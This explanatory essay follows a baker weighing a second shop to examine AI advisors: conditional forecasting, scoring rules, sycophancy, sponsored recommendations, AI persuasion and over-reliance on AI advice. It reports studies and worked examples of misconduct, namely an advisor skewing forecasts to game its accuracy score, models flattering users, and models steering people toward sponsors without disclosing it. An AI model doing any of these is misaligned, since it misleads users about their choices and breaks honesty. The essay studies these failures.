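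An advisor could still help her the way these systems help forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, argues that the systems' main advantage is how quickly they can research and analyse historical rates. It also finds that they are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability. The baker could ask how often second bakeries survive in towns like hers, check the source of that figure, and then adjust it for things the advisor can't look up, such as how well her manager copes when she is away.

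### Forecasting the result of a choice

The baker needs to know what will happen *if* she signs the lease. Most contest questions aren't conditional like this, and an AI that answers them well may not do as well on conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers expected gradual improvement. They thought AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but would not guess how they compared with an average smart person.

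Companies already sell conditional forecasts. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for one such product, explains that it forecasts both branches together so that they stay consistent. The baker can test this consistency herself. Suppose the advisor gives her shop a 70% chance if the bank lends her money for an oven and a 10% chance if it refuses, and gives the bank a 50% chance of lending. Its overall forecast for the shop should then be

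0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%.

If the advisor gives 60% instead, at least one of the four figures is wrong. Four consistent figures can still all be wrong, so passing this test doesn't show that the forecasts are good.

A correct conditional forecast can mislead a baker who takes it for a statement about cause. Suppose owners with savings succeed 80% of the time and owners without savings 40% of the time, and the length of the lease makes no difference. If owners with savings hold three-quarters of the long leases and one-quarter of the short ones, shops with long leases will still succeed 70% of the time and shops with short leases only 50%. A baker without savings who signs a long lease to improve her odds will still have a 40% chance.

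Her remedy is to ask for forecasts that hold the other important facts fixed, such as "if I have no savings and sign the long lease". Astral Codex Ten describes a more thorough version, in which an AI forecasts every combination of the relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for software with enough computing. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works. The method also fails if the list leaves out an important fact.

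Causal forecasts are difficult to test because nobody can replay the same year with one thing changed. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can return to a saved position, change one thing and play on. They can then compare an AI's forecast with what the change does. A game is much simpler than a high street, but it may show whether AI systems confuse conditional and causal questions.

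### When accuracy scoring rewards bad advice

Training an advisor on the accuracy of its conditional forecasts, or choosing the advisor with the best Brier score on them, can backfire because the baker sees only the result of the action she takes.

Suppose she wants to fill the shop on quiet afternoons and has room for one new activity. Option A, afternoon teas, would succeed 60% of the time, and option B, a bread-making class, 20% of the time. Success would bring her 10,000 and failure would cost nothing. The expected Brier loss of an accurate forecast, *p* × (1 − *p*), is 0.24 for A and 0.16 for B. If the advisor forecasts both honestly, she will choose A, and the advisor's expected loss will be 0.24. If it gives A a false 10%, she will choose B. Because she never tries A, nobody will find out that its forecast was false, and the advisor's expected loss will be only 0.16, from its accurate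 forecast for B. The false forecast improves the advisor's expected score but costs her 4,000 on average.

As with the forecast for the bank, training an advisor on accuracy can lead it to steer people towards predictable results, even if it has no motives. If nobody trains advisors this way, customers who compare accuracy records will still tend to favour the ones that steer.

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) credits Othman and Sandholm with the first explicit, formal treatment of a decision-maker who acts on such forecasts. Their main result is that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honesty about every option the advisor's only best strategy. In the afternoon example, as long as the advisor gives A 60%, the baker will choose A whether the advisor gives B 20% or 50%, so no later event can reveal the error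 about B.

Chen and colleagues get round this by having the decision-maker choose partly at random. In the version that *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes, the decision-maker fixes a rule in advance that turns the forecasts into a probability of choosing each option. The baker could announce that she will take the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. She then divides the Brier loss by the chance that the chosen option had of being chosen. With honest forecasts, the expected loss is

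0.95 × (0.24 ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.16 ÷ 0.05) = 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.40.

The division cancels out the chances of selection, so the advisor gains nothing by steering her towards B. If it falsely gives A a 10% chance, the loss on A rises to 0.49 and the total loss to 0.65.

The method works only if she runs the bread class whenever the lottery picks it. That costs her an average of 200 per choice (5% of 4,000), which may be acceptable for afternoon activities, but she would be foolish to let a lottery commit her to a bad five-year lease. The scores also vary widely, because she must multiply the loss by 20 whenever the unlikely option comes up. A company with thousands of small decisions could use the method more easily.

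In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid the lottery by looking only for rules that encourage an advisor to recommend the best option and forecast its result honestly. These rules don't require an honest forecast for every rejected option. The advisor's score must then rise with the decision-maker's own result. One such rule squares the result and subtracts the squared difference between the result and the forecast. When success counts as 1 and failure as 0, the score is one point for success minus the Brier loss, the same formula that Damani and colleagues used in training.

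| Recommendation | Honest forecast | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected score with the result included (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon teas | 60% | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Bread-making class | 20% | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The advisor now does better by recommending the teas. It also gains nothing by exaggerating, since forecasting 90% for the teas would lower its expected score from 0.36 to 0.27.

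The result has to measure what the baker wants. If the advisor earned points only for successful shops, it would recommend opening a second shop even at a 30% chance, because not opening never counts as a success. She can correct this by placing her three outcomes on one scale, with a loss of 60,000 as 0, a gain of 40,000 as 1, and no change as 0.6. Not opening then always earns 0.6² = 0.36, while opening with a chance *p* of success earns *p*² on average. The advisor therefore scores higher by recommending the shop only when *p* is above 0.6, her break-even point. If she also cares about evenings with her family, the scale has to include them.

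Somebody still has to find out how each recommendation turned out, which may take two years for a shop. The calculation also assumes that the advisor gains nothing from the shop owner's decision except a score for accuracy. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* considers advisors who do have a stake in the decision, such as one whom a lender pays for referrals.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

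A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts, as when the baker's bank reads it before deciding on her loan. Even a perfectly calibrated record would then not show whether the advisor had predicted how the shops would do or had caused those outcomes.

Other forecasts become wrong because people act on them. Suppose the baker has an 80% chance of running out of flour before a holiday weekend if she orders nothing extra, and a 5% chance if she orders more. She will order more if the forecast is above 30%. Any forecast above 30% therefore lowers the true chance to 5%, and any forecast of 30% or less leaves it at 80%, so no percentage can be right once she has read it.

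The advisor can solve both problems by giving a figure for each choice. "80% if you order nothing extra and 5% if you do" stays correct whatever she decides. The bank would learn more from "70% with the loan and 10% without it" than from either figure alone, because it could see how much depends on its decision. This works only if readers affect the outcome only through the condition the advisor names. A supplier who sees the 10% might demand payment in advance, which would hurt the shop even if the bank lent the money.

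A good advisor's record can also look terrible when people act on its warnings. If the baker acted on 20 warnings at 80% and only one of the shortages occurred, the Brier score would be about 0.61, twice as bad as that of the advisor that overstated the odds for shops. Leaving those cases out would distort the record differently, because only the warnings she ignored would remain, and she may have ignored them for good reasons that the advisor didn't know. When she receives the odds of a shortage with and without the flour order, she should write down both figures, note whether she ordered the flour, and compare the result with the figure for what she did.

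## Checking for flattery and conflicts of interest

Suppose the baker's site has a true 55% chance of success. If the advisor adds ten percentage points because she sounds keen, it will report 65%, which is above her break-even point of 60%, so she will open. The advisor could also add ten points because a lender pays the company behind it for every loan it arranges. She would see 65% in either case, but they need different checks because flattery comes from how developers train a model and a conflict of interest from who pays for it.

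### How training on approval produces flattery

Developers usually base part of a language model's later training on people's judgements of its replies. Users click a thumbs-up, or paid raters pick the better of two answers, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. When people prefer agreement to good advice, this training makes the model more likely to agree with them at the expense of advising them well.

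A small invented calculation shows when flattery pays. Users approve of a candid "no" 50% of the time. They approve of a flattering "yes" 80% of the time if they don't notice that it is wrong, and 20% of the time if they do. If they notice with probability *q*, the flattering reply wins approval at the rate

0.8 × (1 − *q*) + 0.2 × *q* = 0.8 − 0.6 × *q*.

This is above 50% whenever *q* is below 0.5, so training favours the flattering reply unless users catch at least half the mistakes. A user who asks for the capital of France can look it up before rating the answer. The baker rates the advice within a minute but doesn't learn how the shop did until two years later, so her *q* is close to zero.

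Planning invites flattery in other ways too. The advisor usually hears only one side of the story, such as the baker's complaint that her landlord's terms are unreasonable. The baker also tends to favour an option before she asks, and her wording shows it. "How should I finance my second shop?" assumes she will open the shop, and an advisor can answer it well without questioning the plan. She may read a plain list of lenders as approval. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often read even neutral replies that way.

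The best-known example of AI flattery is from April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model's replies excessively flattering. The company later explained that it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback.

### How often models flatter, and with what effect

Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, endorsed what a user had done or proposed to do. They report that, overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points rather than a relative increase. On general questions about personal matters, people endorsed the action 39% of the time and the gap was 48, which would put the models at about 87%. A relative increase also can't be calculated for another of their tests, which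 used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, because the forum sided with the writer in 0% of these cases and the models did in 51%.

The rates leave out replies that took no clear position. The median model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so the models did not simply say yes to everybody. Several of the models, such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are also old now.

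The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where others had judged them to be at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table compares participants who received flattering responses with those who received critical ones.

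| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, in a warm or neutral style | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the flattering source more and were more inclined to use it again. Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken the reply's effect on their judgement. Some participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" when it had only echoed their view.

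These experiments had no neutral version, so part of each difference may come from the criticism rather than the flattery. In the imagined conflicts, the criticism was deserved, at least according to the forum. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been right, so a chatbot that makes people apologise more is not necessarily giving them better advice. The results do show that one conversation can change how people see a dispute. If the advisor agrees with the baker that her landlord is unreasonable, she may refuse a small concession that would have saved the deal.

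### What Anthropic measured and changed

A newer Anthropic study of guidance conversations used an automated classifier to check whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 = 0.03, out of 0.09). In typical failures, Claude agreed that a partner was at fault after hearing only one side, or read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user asked it to.

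The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Pressure is a plausible cause, and Anthropic suggests that Claude's training to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder to stay neutral under pressure. But users pushed back most often about relationships, where one-sided accounts are common anyway, so some of the difference may come from the subject.

Anthropic then used these patterns to write artificial relationship scenarios for training its next models. In these scenarios, users criticised Claude's first assessment or supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude produced two replies to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles for Claude's behaviour. To test the new model, Anthropic had it continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were its own. Models tend to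 stay consistent within a conversation, so this made it harder for the new model to change course. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6, and the rate also fell in other areas.

The company says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many things change between one model and the next. The halved rate also doesn't mean that the 25% fell to 12.5% in everyday use, since the test used conversations chosen because earlier models had failed in them. Claude did the grading throughout, although staff checked a small sample by hand. The result is still encouraging, because it suggests that developers can reduce flattery if they look for it.

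### When somebody else pays

A developer has less reason to remove a bias that earns it money. Suppose a lender pays the developer 500 for each baker who takes out a loan. If this baker borrows and opens with a 55% chance of success, the developer earns 500 while she loses 5,000 on average. If the advisor talks her out of it, the developer earns nothing.

Advertising in chatbots has made such arrangements more likely. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) report in *Just Ask for a Table* that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. An ad beside the answer need not change the advice. It is more worrying if the company tells the model to favour a sponsor in the answer. Researchers have tested how models respond to such instructions, but their experiments don't show whether any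 particular company gives them.

In the main experiment in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models acted as travel assistants and had to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. The models' instructions, which a customer would not normally see, suggested favouring sponsors but did not require it. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor.

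In a second experiment, customers asked for a particular flight that had no sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had looked comparatively loyal in the first experiment, failed to disclose it in 98% of such cases. The researchers found no false statements about the flights, so a customer who checked every fact would have found no errors.

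Maier and colleagues repeated the work with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI ones. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time according to one grading model, and 71% according to another that graded the same replies. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was the assistant, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, but raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. An AI advisor may therefore suggest more expensive loans to a baker who mentions her healthy savings, even if the advisor's company earns little extra from them.

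These tests used simulated customers. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book to keep. A random fifth of the catalogue was secretly sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The detection score in the table is the share of sponsored books among those that participants named as promoted. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

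| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot tried to persuade them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same as the third row, but the chatbot hid its purpose | 40.7% | 9.5% |

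Persuasion had a large effect, but position in the list made little difference. The labels hardly helped, and the fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. Participants in every group were about equally likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar. The experiment therefore measures how easily a chatbot can redirect a choice, not how much harm this does. A lender that can afford to pay for referrals may well charge more for its loans, so the baker has more to lose than the readers did.

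A developer can also have its own interests, even without advertisers. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) asks whether a model might slant its political answers towards a party that has paid the company, or towards the views of the company's owners. The baker might face a more ordinary conflict of interest when she asks the chatbot whether she needs an accountant or can manage with its paid version.

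### What a disloyal advisor could do

A disloyal AI advisor would be less worrying if people could resist its arguments as easily as a salesman's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

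Compared with an unrelated chat, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Then 43 of the debaters returned for coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their shift rose to 9.7 points, a gain that could easily be chance, and was still 4.1 points smaller than the AI's.

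The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it says. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

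In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, more than three times the 6.6 pence increase achieved by professional fundraisers.

When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about political views, which people can revise, but a baker who signs a five-year lease on the day of the conversation is still bound by it after the effect has faded.

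These AI systems had instructions to persuade, which an ordinary advisor may not have. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers. The study didn't include experienced salespeople, against whom the AI might do worse. Still, it shows that feeling convinced is weak evidence of good advice. The baker can reduce the pressure by asking for the three most important reasons and checking those. Short replies won't remove the pressure. When the researchers limited the length and speed of the AI's replies, it still changed opinions about as much as a coached debater did.

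### What the law asks of human advisers

Human advisers can also profit from giving bad advice. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, firms paid to advise on shares and other securities owe their clients a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, explained in a 2019 interpretation that the duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. The adviser must also disclose conflicts of interest clearly enough for the client to understand them and decide whether to accept them. A firm that takes payments from a fund can't meet this requirement by saying that it "may" have a conflict.

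SEC staff stated in 2017 that the duty also applies to robo-advisers, which manage investments by algorithm. It is less clear when the duty would cover a general chatbot that answers a question about shares. The baker's lease and oven loan are not securities, so the Act would not cover advice about them, even from a human adviser.

In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring investment firms that use predictive technology, including AI, to eliminate or neutralise conflicts that put the firm's interests first, instead of only disclosing them. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The e-book experiment gives some support for going beyond disclosure, because most people who saw a clear label still followed the sponsored advice.

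Other rules cover a wider range of AI advice but are less strict. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices in the United States, and Wu and colleagues argue that a chatbot could violate it by hiding a sponsorship. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. Neither law requires a chatbot to put the user's interests first. A chatbot that recommends a sponsor's slightly more expensive loan and discloses the sponsorship would probably comply with both, so the baker has to do some of the checking herself.

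### Five tests the baker can run

She can start with her dispute with the landlord. In separate conversations, she describes the same facts first as herself and then as the landlord would, and asks each time who is being unreasonable. If the advisor sides with whoever is writing, she can't rely on its verdict. Writing the landlord's version also makes her set out his reasons, which a flattering advisor would probably omit. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

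Next she hides her preference by describing the shop, the market stall and the option of changing nothing in the same tone and at similar length. She asks for the odds and main risks of each. This works only if the advisor has no record of what she wants, so she should turn off its memory of earlier conversations. Memory can also change how people use an advisor. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Those whose chatbot remembered them or had a profile of them differed from the rest in how they sought advice and what they shared. But how competent participants found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, so turning off the memory won't stop a regular user from feeling close to it.

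The third test is to reverse the preference. The baker asks for the shop's chance of success three times with each wording, always in a new conversation. These results are invented.

| What she adds to the facts | Three answers | Average |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't wait to open it." | 70%, 75%, 80% | 75% |
| Nothing | 55%, 60%, 65% | 60% |
| "I'm hoping for a reason not to." | 45%, 50%, 55% | 50% |

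Her mood changed the average by 25 points, enough to move it across her break-even point. A small difference could be reasonable, since keen owners may work harder, but the advisor should be able to give that reason. The neutral figure of 60% is the best starting point of the three, though it can still be wrong.

She can also push back without offering evidence. If the advisor estimates 55% and she says only that this seems too low, it should ask what she knows or keep its estimate. If it moves to 70%, it is giving in to pressure. In a new conversation, she should support the objection with a real fact, such as the landlord cutting the rent by a fifth, and the estimate should rise. An advisor that keeps its estimate both times is ignoring evidence and is no more useful than one that gives in to pressure.

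None of these tests will reveal a sponsor, because an advisor that favours one lender may do so whatever she says about her mood. To detect sponsorship, she has to ask about the sponsor's rival. It is also worth asking whether the recommendation is sponsored, but a "no" proves little because models often fail to disclose sponsorship. Maier and colleagues had more success with a request of fewer than 30 tokens (short pieces of text) that told the model to list every flight in a neutral table first and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% for the ten open models, and from 53% to zero for the two from OpenAI. Asking the model to act as an independent travel advisor was much less effective, with the open models still recommending sponsored flights 20% of the time.

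The successful request also told the model to choose by price, so the table may only partly explain the result. The model was also given both flights, whereas an advisor can leave a rival lender out of its table, so the baker should name one herself. Suppose the advisor recommends a two-year loan of 30,000 at 9% a year, with interest on the full sum until she repays it at the end. A local credit union charges 7% on the same terms, plus a fee of 300. The first loan costs her 5,400 and the second 4,500, so the advisor needs a good reason for preferring the first, such as a faster decision. She can also check whether the advisor favors its own maker by asking what an accountant, a free product or a competitor's chatbot would do better for her.

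## How people respond to machine advice

The baker's tests tell her something about her advisor, but she can still ignore its sound advice or believe its flattery, which does most of its harm when believed. Psychologists were studying how people use advice long before chatbots existed. People avoid machines in some experiments and defer to them in others, and much of this difference comes from what the participants had to do.

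### How far advice moves an estimate

In the judge-advisor set-up, where participants answer both before and after they see advice, researchers can measure how far a numerical estimate moves. They call this the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose the baker first gives her second shop a 50% chance of success. Her advisor says 80%, and she settles on 74%. The weight she gave the advice is (74 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 0.8, meaning she moved four-fifths of the way to the advisor's estimate. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. It is undefined if her first estimate was already 80%, because the formula would divide by zero.

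Her decision can depend on this number. A weight of one-third would bring her to 60%, exactly her break-even point, so any greater weight would lead her to open the shop.

How much weight the advice deserves depends on who is usually closer to the truth. If her errors and the advisor's are independent, and neither of them tends to guess too high or too low, the best weight is

her average squared error ÷ (her average squared error + the advisor's average squared error).

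The best weight to put on the advisor's estimate is 0.5 if she and the advisor are equally accurate. If she is typically off by 20 percentage points and the advisor by 10, it is 400 ÷ (400 + 100) = 0.8. If the errors are reversed, it is 0.2. So nobody can tell whether a weight of 0.8 is sensible or reckless without knowing how accurate both of them are.

### Discounting people and deferring to machines

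Most of the early experiments used human advisors. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) asked people what year historical events happened, showed them someone else's estimate and let them revise their own. People favoured their first answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites a 2006 review by Bonaccio and Dalal as finding this to be typical. People usually move about a third of the way towards an advisor's estimate, even when averaging the two estimates would be more accurate. Yaniv attributed this to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's.

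The habit does little harm when the advisor is only as accurate as the person. Under the formula's assumptions, giving the advice a weight of one-third then cuts the person's average squared error by 44%, compared with 50% for the best weight. The habit does much more harm when the advisor's typical error is half the person's, because the same weight then leaves an average squared error more than twice what the best weight would give.

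Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues found a different mistake in experiments with a simplified flight simulator. Participants watched a set of gauges, some with the help of a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid tended to miss problems that it failed to announce, and they sometimes followed its instructions even when the gauges showed that it was wrong. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking for oneself.

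The baker could make both mistakes. She might trust the advisor over her lease, or never ask about the service charge because the advisor didn't mention it. The weight of advice doesn't measure this omission, since she never made a first estimate of the charge. Marcoccia and colleagues note that the same group of psychologists later found people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for their accuracy.

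### Why people avoid an algorithm in one experiment and prefer it in another

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published experiments in which participants had to predict outcomes such as how well business students had done on their course. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw the results. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model chose it less often than those who hadn't, even though it had been more accurate than the human forecaster. The researchers called this *algorithm aversion*.

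Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, which they called *algorithm appreciation*. Their participants estimated quantities, such as the weight of a person in a photograph, and then saw a number described as coming from either an algorithm or other people. They relied more on the same number when they were told it came from an algorithm.

| | Aversion (2015) | Appreciation (2019) |
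|---|---|---|
| Had participants seen the algorithm make mistakes? | Yes, those who avoided it most | No |
| What did they have to do? | Hand the forecasts to the model or to a person | Adjust their own estimate |
| Who was the alternative? | A human forecaster, often the participant | Usually other people |

A person who expects a machine to be exact may lose faith in it after one visible mistake. Someone who would never let an algorithm decide for her may still move her own estimate halfway towards the algorithm's. People who think highly of their own judgement may rank an algorithm's judgement above a stranger's but below their own. Logg and colleagues found that participants' preference for algorithmic advice shrank when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own.

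A later set of experiments showed both patterns. In *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice*, Merkle (2025) gave 1,176 people investment recommendations from ChatGPT or from a financial professional, with money at stake. Participants followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often than the professional's. This tendency weakened when they saw how the investments turned out, as the 2015 result would suggest. Most people picked the human when they could choose their advisor.

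How people respond to AI advice also depends on which human adviser the AI is compared with. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes an experiment with 376 people, who were more likely to listen to investment advice from a romantic partner than from an AI. They were also more likely to listen to a partner who had used AI than to the AI alone. The experiment is weak evidence of how people would rank the AI against a bank clerk they had never met.

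Surveys about hypothetical advice are weaker evidence. The Conversation's *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?* reports that 3,600 Americans were generally less likely to say they would follow stock-market advice if AI had a part in it. The participants received no advice and risked no money, and people often rely on AI more or less than they say they do.

### When the chatbot is wrong on purpose

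The algorithms in the older experiments mostly supplied a bare number. Chatbots also give reasons, which Yaniv thought people lacked when they discounted advice.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles based on the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

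Futurism reports on an experiment in which 359 people could consult a chatbot. When they did, they followed its correct answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. These rates exclude the questions people answered without consulting it, so they probably overstate how readily people would accept advice they hadn't asked for.

The small gap between the two rates matters at least as much as how high they both are. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and people follow its right and wrong answers at these rates. They will accept about 90% of its advice, and about 18% of what they accept will be wrong, compared with 20% if they accepted everything, so their scrutiny helps very little. They will also reject more right answers (5.8% of all cases) than wrong ones (4.0%).

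Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. People did better when they were paid for right answers and told after each question how they had done, but a faulty chatbot still made them less accurate. Surrender was more common among people who trusted AI more and among those who enjoyed effortful thinking less.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

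Instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, a planner can often admit that she doesn't know yet. Marcoccia and colleagues tested whether AI makes people less likely to do this. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always answered incorrectly. Participants could decline to answer any question.

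In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. In a second experiment, which used stored AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. Across all groups with no money at stake, participants without AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 9.2% for those with AI. Some participants with AI must have replaced a correct answer, or one they could have worked out, with the AI's.

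The third experiment (812 people) also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Half the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Answered correctly | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
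| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

Under this payment rule, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. By the figures in the table, a participant playing for money would lose about 8 cents over the six questions without AI and about 38 cents with it. With money at stake, people asked the AI for help slightly less often (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4) and were right more often. In a later experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and people declined to answer just as rarely.

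The fall in refusals could still reflect sensible delegation. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't, because the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. If chatbots had usually been right when they used them before, accepting an answer was a reasonable habit that failed on unusual questions. The researchers also tried three leading models, which all missed the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM interviewed Capraro about it in July 2026.

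The rise in confidence is harder to excuse. A baker who doesn't know whether the council will require a new extractor duct will probably ring the council. If a chatbot tells her the council won't require one, she may feel that she knows and not ring.

### An assistant that is always wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn from experience which advisors to believe. Participants first answered 30 questions on science, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and answered them again. The AI advisor had instructions to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true.

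In the clearest experiment, with 420 people, the assistant argued for either the right answer on all of the first four questions or the wrong answer on all four. Only some participants learned after each question whether they had been right. For the fifth question, the researchers picked one that the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the participants who had a full conversation gave up their right answer.

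| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Participants saw the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not see them | 38% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answers learned to doubt the bad assistant. Those who didn't learned nothing useful, and the difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance. An earlier experiment ended with a question that participants felt unsure about. Without feedback, the bad assistant persuaded people 89% of the time even after four wrong answers in a row, about as often as the good one (90%).

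This is worse than the result in Yaniv and Kleinberger, whose participants could to some extent tell good advisors from bad ones without feedback. Jones and colleagues suggest that a very wide or absurd range of dates gave poor advisors away. A question with two plausible answers offers fewer such clues, and a fluent argument may make the remaining ones harder to notice. On the last question, participants who had a conversation with the assistant adopted its answer 42% of the time, compared with 17% for those who saw only a one-line message stating it.

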